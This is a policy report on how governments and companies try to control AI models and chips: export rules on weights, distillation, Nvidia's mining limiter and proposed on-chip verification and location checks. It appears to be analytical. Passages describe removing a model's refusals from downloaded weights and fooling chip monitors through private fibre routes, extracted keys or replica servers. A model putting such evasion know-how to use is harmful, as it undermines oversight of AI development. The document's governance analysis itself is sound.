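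The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it, because source code can direct a computer without conveying anything to the user. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers write source code for people to read, and that speech doesn't lose its constitutional protection just because it also has a function. They objected to the licensing system because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline for a decision once an application reached the president, and applicants who were refused could not go to court.

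This ruling is not a binding precedent, although it is often cited as proof that code is speech. In September 1999 the court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never happened. According to an EFF case archive, Bernstein's lawyers instead asked to return the case to the lower court, which could consider the rule changes of 14 January 2000. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal commentary, describes the government's strategy as loosening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

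The case ended in October 2003 without a ruling on the newer rules. A government lawyer had assured the judge that researchers working together at conferences would not have to email officials about every change to an algorithm. The judge accepted such promises and dismissed the case (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*), but Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce the rules against a specific activity. Another appeals court had held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision still stands.

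These cases may give only limited protection to someone who publishes an AI model's weights. The Ninth Circuit relied on people's ability to read source code, and it expressly left open the status of object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Weights seem closer to object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and follow an argument in them. A developer could reply that publishing weights is how AI researchers share results. If a court accepted that, a licensing system with no clear criteria or deadlines would be vulnerable for the same reasons as the encryption rules.

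### A narrow control on AI software in 2020

In January 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a much smaller control on AI software. It required a licence to export certain programs for analysing satellite images and similar data to any country except Canada, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software* (2020). BIS thought such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

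The definition covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model suited to images, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of three-dimensional measurements). The software also needed a graphical interface in which the user could pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house. A script that did the same work without such an interface would have been outside the rule.

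The control was separate from the department's wider study of which AI technologies to restrict, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020). The United States imposed it alone, so suppliers in other countries did not face the same restriction. Such a control expires after a year unless officials extend it or move the software to another category (Seidel, 2021). Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports that BIS extended this one to January 2022.

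The rule could keep a foreign buyer from getting a finished American product, but it could do much less to stop a foreign team with its own programmers from building a similar one. General tools for training neural networks were already free to download, and American export rules mostly exempt published software. BIS may have accepted this limit because the rule's narrow definition did not restrict ordinary AI research. A broader rule would have had the same problem with published software and drawn objections from more people.

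### The 2025 export control on weights

Five years later BIS went further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared in the Federal Register five days before Biden left office. Most of the rule covered chip exports, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

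The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer needed a licence to send such a model's weights to many countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries didn't need a licence if they stored the weights securely, except for destinations under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology.

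BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists two large exemptions. The first was for open-weight models of any size. BIS had concluded that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh the risks", according to a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong. The second was for any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

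The second exemption makes sense, but it let other developers weaken the American rule. Each time someone published a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt, an effect the essay calls a ratchet. A Chinese company, for example, could have loosened an American export control by releasing a good enough open model.

Under the first exemption, an American company could have published its weights for the whole world without a licence, but would have needed one to send them to a single customer in India. Earlier encryption rules had similarly treated code in a book differently from code on a disk. BIS had a practical reason to exempt published weights, since most developers of the best closed models did not want to give them away. The exemption also avoided a fight over whether the government could require a licence to publish.

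BIS let approved data-centre operators offer foreigners remote access to the models, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), but it tried to keep the weights from leaking out through that access. Operators had to work out how quickly data could leave through each connection to the model. If someone could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, that connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only accepted questions and returned answers.

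For a model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each, the file is a terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a connection that allowed more than

10^12 bytes / (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

would have needed the narrow interface. That is about 16,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, which a popular chatbot easily exceeds.

Few models would have qualified at first. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 operations by April 2025.

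No company ever had to comply, because the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before the main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. It also told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified this by saying that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last complaint was mainly about chips. The announcement did not mention weights, so it did not argue that controlling them was unworkable.

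But an announcement can't repeal a regulation, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the refusal to enforce it counted as a new rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found no formal repeal by mid-2026. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the repeal came later, and it seems to have been part of the chip rule that took effect on 19 November.

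The control on weights was law for about 22 months but was never enforced. It might have worked reasonably well on the few large companies that held such weights, because they already wanted to keep the weights secret. A licence requirement would not have stopped a thief, though the storage rules might have.

The rule of 19 November returned to controlling hardware. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company can cut off a customer's access to its data centre but can't take back a copied file.

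### Staged release, hosted access and licences

Companies were trying to control their own models well before the Diffusion Rule. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It gradually published larger versions and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

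The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but it could not have lasted much longer. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had published its method, so others could build the model without its weights. By 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could reproduce it in a day for $672.

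When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access through an online service. This form of software control has worked best. A company that runs the service can see requests, filter answers, suspend customers, and change the rules overnight. If it discovers a new kind of misuse, it can update the one copy that everybody uses. Governments can also give orders to the company. The Trump administration could make Anthropic suspend access to a model in 2026 because Anthropic controlled that access.

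Hosted access depends on the company keeping the weights secret. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but any of them could pass the file on. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not find them all.

Meta and other developers also attach licence conditions to the weights they publish, such as a ban on military use or a requirement that large companies ask permission. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool from one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said this broke its terms, but it couldn't switch the model off. Licences influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they have little effect on people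 who already intend to break the law.

### Open weights and removable safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and hosted services add filters around the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and can also train the refusals away. *Public Safety*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concludes that the protections available for closed models don't work reliably once the weights are widely available. A more promising approach is to weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before release, so that less of it remains if someone removes the refusals. But the agency says researchers still have a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work.

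Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. That is true, but a developer can delete a dangerous version of a closed model that a customer fine-tuned on its servers, while it may never learn of one made from downloaded weights.

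The article proposes that the government ban open models that fail a safety review, though it notes that many people think this is impossible. It quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right about models that have already been released. A review before release could still matter for developers within reach of the law, because they could still withhold the weights.

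Even after publication, the largest models are much easier to copy than to run. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a cheap disk, but holding them in memory takes at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. A government could ask cloud companies not to run a particular model, which would inconvenience casual users, but anyone with their own server could still run it, and smaller models run on a laptop.

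*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes that developers release models in stages or tiers based on risk instead of choosing between fully open and fully closed. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. Until the last stage, a developer can stop the release if tests reveal a problem. This approach works less well if a rival publishes an equally strong model in the meantime.

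### Disputes over distillation

Even if a model's weights are secret, a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. Distillation is not itself illegal, however, so the companies rely mostly on contract law. They can sue a customer who breaks the terms, but a contract doesn't normally bind someone who finds the outputs on a public website, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce in China.

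The more immediate remedy is to close the customer's account, if the company can identify it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, no more than an enthusiastic ordinary user might have. Anthropic could find the accounts only by looking for patterns across many of them, and by then the outputs had left its servers.

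The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released a powerful open-weight model called Kimi K3. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes a debate over whether unauthorised distillation would justify American restrictions on open-weight models, and argues against such restrictions. They could stop American companies from using Kimi K3, but Moonshot had already published the model and would keep whatever it had learned.

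On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

The Chinese officials have a point, since American laboratories also distil models, usually their own, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, even perfect enforcement of the terms would slow Chinese developers only somewhat.

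American companies can make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, limiting how much each customer can ask, and checking who the customers are. All of these measures also make the service less useful to honest customers, and a company that sells answers cannot stop every buyer from using them to train a model.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Software can also restrict what a chip does after someone has bought it. In early 2021, people were buying so many of Nvidia's graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid miners for performing huge numbers of calculations, that gamers couldn't find cards in shops. So when Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February, it made the card detect Ethereum mining and cut its mining speed by about half.

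Nvidia said hackers could not remove the limit just by editing the driver, the program a computer uses to operate the card. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another through what the company called a secure handshake.

Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that accidentally included internal development code, which turned off the limit on some computers. The card accepted the driver as genuine, so nobody had to break the handshake. Nvidia withdrew the file, but miners had already saved copies and could keep using them as long as they avoided updates.

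Nvidia tried again in May 2021 with new versions of its cards that the leaked driver could not unlock. The cards recognised mining from the way a program behaved, so this time programmers altered their mining software to weaken the card's response. By August 2021 one program had restored about 70% of the normal speed, and by May 2022 another had restored all of it. Four months later Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer served a purpose.

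## What would controls built into chips do, and did the thresholds lead to them?

Nvidia's mining limit was an early attempt to make a chip enforce a rule after its sale. Since 2023, researchers have proposed more ambitious versions for AI, in which chips would record what they compute, prove their location, or stop working unless they have permission to run. These controls could address false compute reports by developers, hidden training runs, and the smuggling of chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them.

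### Why chips are easier to track than code

Unlike an algorithm or a file of weights, a chip can be in only one place at a time and has to be manufactured. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced equipment. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were data-centre AI chips, so a rule aimed at them would not affect phones and cars.

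Governments could count AI chips at the factory and track them from there, which they can't do with software. Tracking chips wouldn't stop anyone from copying a finished model, and many of the millions of chips already in use lack the security features that the proposals need.

### Shavit's scheme: snapshots, transcripts and inspections

The first detailed design for checking training runs came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). It combines records on the chip with visits from inspectors:

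1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, and the firmware stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights.
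3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript that led to those weights. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match.
5. Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting from factory records, so that a developer can't leave some chips out of the sample.

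The comparison works because a model's data and settings almost entirely determine its weights, so a developer would find it very hard to invent a different training history that produced the same weights. To protect trade secrets, the re-runs would take place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and inspectors would see only whether the run followed the rules.

Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. Take a hidden run of about 10^25 operations, spread over a year. At full speed it would need 314 Nvidia H100s. If the developer owns 100,000 of them, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part and holds a snapshot from the past 30 days is

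(314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

The 0.95 is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot in 30 days. The chance that n inspections all miss the run is (1 − 0.003)^n, which falls to 10% when n is about 770. Inspectors who checked 770 chips over the year, less than 1% of the total, would have a 90% chance of catching the run.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do this worldwide, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100-equivalents, more than the 20.2 million in the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used.

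Catching small runs would take many more inspections, because fewer chips take part. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would have to check 24,300 of the same 100,000 chips each year. As algorithms improve and smaller runs produce dangerous models, the scheme would need increasingly more inspections.

The sampling is also too coarse to enforce the exact threshold. A snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold can't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees the 90% chance only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. For a run the developer has declared, the transcript would give a much more precise count.

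In principle, the scheme would expose both false reports and hidden runs. It would also reveal some diverted chips, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip couldn't show it to an inspector. But its central step, checking transcripts, doesn't work reliably yet. Other researchers have fooled early methods, and Shavit leaves a provably secure one to future work. Firmware also can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and a developer could use those for a hidden run.

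Shavit cites Nvidia's mining limit as a similar use of firmware. That precedent is not very reassuring, but miners' chips were never subject to inspection. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its firmware, but that most such attacks would leave visible damage.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export controls raise the simpler problem of checking whether a chip is still in the country the exporter shipped it to. GPS is a poor solution because its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing the chip's replies instead.

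A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so the server can tell which chip answered. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

D = 200 × T

D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres, and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. IAPS works through an example with a landmark in Osaka, Japan, using real measurements between data centres:

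| Where the chip is | One-way time | Greatest possible distance from Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km |

A circle of 933 kilometres around Osaka doesn't reach China, so the Tokyo chip can't be there. The Shanghai chip's circle includes much of China but also all of Japan, and a chip in Japan could reply slowly if its internet traffic took an indirect route. The method can therefore clear an honest owner but can't prove that a chip has gone to China, so a regulator would treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate.

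An owner who delays the replies only makes the circle larger and the chip look more suspicious. To make a chip seem closer than it is, a smuggler needs a faster route, such as a private fibre line that avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. A regulator could rule that out by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to 1,400 kilometres and reach into China. IAPS found that this stricter test might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are.

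Smugglers could also attack the landmarks or extract a chip's private key and put it in another device. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

Even an imperfect location check would make some existing smuggling tricks harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to smuggle chips to China, using non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing servers. A replica might fool an inspector who only reads labels, but it couldn't sign a reply to a landmark. The check wouldn't help while chips are in transit or in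 a warehouse, because they have to be running and online to answer.

Location verification is the cheapest of the main proposals and the closest to being used. IAPS estimated that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald expect the firmware alone to cost up to $1 million, and a network of landmarks to cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher estimate is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

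Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could have a working system in about a year. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would take two to four years.

Location checks address chip diversion but do almost nothing about false compute reports. IAPS suggests that regulators could also use the checks to notice large groups of chips in one area, such as clusters above the reporting threshold in Biden's order, 10^20 operations a second. But regulators still wouldn't know what the chips were computing.

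### Operating licences that expire

A regulator that finds a smuggled chip abroad usually can't collect it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes building AI chips that need a renewable licence to run. A security module on the chip would block it from running unless its firmware was genuine and up to date and its licence was still valid. The manufacturer or a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of one whose owner refused a legally required check.

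Such licences are already in commercial use. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay, and a research proposal for an AI chip that would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired.

A licence could also expire after a fixed amount of work instead of on a fixed date, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use one up in about 29 days, and a training run of 10^25 operations would need 10,000 licences. The number of licences a developer used would give an upper bound on its total compute, as a cloud bill does, but would also cover chips the developer owned.

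That ceiling would make it hard to hide a very large run, but it wouldn't show how the developer divided its compute between training and serving customers. A company with millions of paying customers needs a huge number of licences to answer their questions. It could use some of those licences to train a model and under-report the compute it used. Licences work best against diverted chips, because the regulator only has to stop renewing the licences.

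CNAS proposed introducing the system in stages. A firmware update could deliver the first licences, then manufacturers would make chips that showed signs of tampering and eventually chips that resisted it. In the first stage, an owner might avoid the licence requirement by reinstalling old firmware. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says the protection is probably too weak and new chips may be necessary.

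A single security module gives attackers one target. Another design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, each of which controls a necessary part of the chip. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits, at 40,000 transistors each, would take less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for the defences used in payment cards.

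### A sealed enclosure and a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, along with a separate "guarantee processor". All data to or from the chip would pass through this processor, which could count the operations and sign the result.

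The devices used for a training run would then combine their records. A regulator could receive a single statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, without learning the exact figure or anything about the model's design. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private key and could no longer sign anything. Designers could also make the device destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

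Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, or governments could have it enforce rules. It might, for instance, halt a training run above a certain size unless the developer added specified safety tests. A group of states could control the rules jointly, so that no single government could change them. The processor would need an update about every three months and would block the chip if the owner didn't install it.

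FlexHEGs could in principle deal with all three problems. The compute figure would come from a device the developer couldn't alter, which would prevent many false reports. A set of devices could prove that none of them had been used in a run above the limit, and each could check its own location. But the proof would cover only chips with the enclosure, so a regulator would still need a chip directory, inspections or intelligence to rule out a hidden run on other chips.

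An accurate meter also couldn't determine which compute counts under the law. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data but leaves out failed experiments, and a chip can't distinguish the two from the arithmetic alone. Someone would have to label which jobs belonged to which model, and a developer could mislabel them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on judging misuse, since a chip used to search for software flaws can't determine whether its owner wants to fix them or exploit them.

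Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. When they wrote, the security features on Nvidia's chips didn't yet protect jobs that ran across many chips, as every frontier training run does. For an early version, they suggest using a server's network card as the guarantee processor and protecting the server with locks, seals and cameras. That might satisfy a regulator overseeing a domestic company, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a rival state.

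### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Design | Problem it would address | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and transcripts | False reports and hidden runs | Requires R&D | Developers may be able to fake transcripts |
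| Location by signal delay | Diverted chips | Near-term for the software version | Faster private routes and stolen keys |
| Renewable licences built into chips | Diverted chips and some hidden runs | Requires R&D | Physical attacks on the licence check |
| FlexHEG | False reports, hidden runs and diverted chips | Requires R&D | No proven enclosure or guarantee processor |

Inspectors can already visit data centres, and Ansari rates a chip registry as near-term. But the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip compute meters, proof of training and built-in off-switches, are among the least mature.

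This is partly because a treaty has to work against governments. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can largely deal with those. A government can take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but it would struggle to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat.

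A chip made with a backdoor could pass every later check. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. Ansari considers perfect protection unrealistic and proposes aiming for chips on which tampering leaves evidence, as the IAEA does with nuclear equipment.

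CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones. If companies started a full effort in December 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China or other countries might make more of their own advanced chips, in which case the few companies that now dominate the industry could no longer put the controls into nearly every AI chip.

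### Did failed thresholds produce these proposals?

Shavit published the snapshot scheme in March 2023, seven months before Biden set the first compute threshold, so the idea of hardware controls did not come from governments trying thresholds and finding that they couldn't check them. Shavit was already worried about verification, but for rules that governments might adopt later. Shavit argued that companies and rival states may want to be more careful but can't know whether their competitors are doing the same.

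The scheme and the thresholds both came from scaling laws, which gave lawmakers a reason to regulate AI by compute and engineers a reason to measure compute.

Smuggling was a separate motive, and a stronger one for some of the proposals. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the authorities had no way to know where a chip was or who owned it after export.

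Location verification is mainly meant to address chip smuggling, and it would be useful even if no government had ever set a compute threshold. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location verification, is also about exports. CNAS presents export enforcement as an especially promising early use of licences. In December 2024, it again listed preventing smuggling first among the benefits, along with narrower export restrictions that would do less harm to American companies (CNAS 2024).

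The US government's interest in on-chip controls also began with exports. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department asked for public comments on the idea in an export-control rule dated 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed his order. Ansari reports that one suggestion was to limit how fast a chip could exchange data with chips outside an approved group, which would make it harder to build a large cluster.

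FlexHEG has more varied origins. Petrie and colleagues expect two forces to drive its development: "Demand for improved model security, and US export controls." They hoped that the AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements would create a market for the technology, but the Trump administration announced the rule's end a month after the date of their report. The longer-term aim is a treaty, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance.

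Some authors do connect their proposals to the thresholds. In January 2024, CNAS wrote that on-chip mechanisms could let developers "credibly report" large training runs, "as called for by a recent White House Executive Order". O'Gara and colleagues wrote that signed measurements from chips would be "valuable for regulatory compliance" with rules such as Biden's order and the AI Act. Both present compliance with the thresholds as a use for the technology, but neither describes a threshold that had already failed.

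Ansari's 2026 review comes closest to supporting the idea that problems with the thresholds led to controls built into chips. Ansari criticises existing rules for "a reliance on self-reported compute figures" and presents hardware as a way to fill the gap. But most of the main designs already existed by then, and the review cites no case in which a developer lied and a regulator failed to notice.

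The thresholds seem to have influenced what the hardware should measure more than whether anyone proposed it. They gave researchers a specific claim to verify, that training a model took more or less than a fixed number of operations, and a law that made the answer matter. Without the thresholds, there would still have been a strong case for locating and disabling smuggled chips, but the case for a tamper-proof operation counter would have depended much more on treaties that no government had signed.

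## Would chip-based rules be easier to enforce?

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make exporters show that their chips haven't ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bill targets smuggling and doesn't limit training, but it is the best available test of whether chip-based rules are easier to enforce than compute-threshold rules, because its opponents have had a year and a half to look for weaknesses.

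### From a short bill to the annual defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that August, but Congress didn't enact it.

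Interest revived in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

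In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the 2027 defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the bill in July while the Senate's was stuck, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

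Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law in some form. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the earlier versions differ in important ways. Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March text doubled most of the original deadlines. The June amendment kept the longer deadlines and loosened one of the duties.

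| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce must require a security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year, but Commerce may leave reporting out |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

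Commerce would have up to two more years after the study to require the stronger mechanisms. If the Act passes this month with the later schedule, the first checks would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not be required until the end of 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

### A chip rule that need not change the chip

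U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" very broadly. It could use software, firmware or hardware, or it could be physical. The committee's text kept that definition and added examples, and Commerce would choose among them. Huizenga's June version lists:

- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another firm Commerce trusts, that it can account for all its chips
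- "ping-based" checks, which time a chip's replies to a server at a known place
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't been diverted.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Norway, while a little-known reseller in a smuggling hub would have to let its chips answer pings. That is a sensible way to use limited staff, but signed statements share a weakness with compute thresholds because both rely on self-reporting. An inspector can at least check a statement about chips by going to the building and counting them, which isn't possible for a developer's report that it used 8 × 10^24 operations last spring.

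Counting chips works only if their owner can't move them in time for the inspection. Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, and that an owner with warning could bring chips back or hide them. Nuclear inspectors use random visits for this reason. The text would let Commerce order unannounced visits but wouldn't require them.

The June version of the law is also narrower than the ambitious designs. It does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. Its requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, where Pilz and colleagues found about three quarters of the AI computing performance in their data. The leading attempt at a chip-based rule could therefore work entirely through software updates, visits and paperwork, and it would not help anyone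 check the compute figures that American developers report at home.

### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

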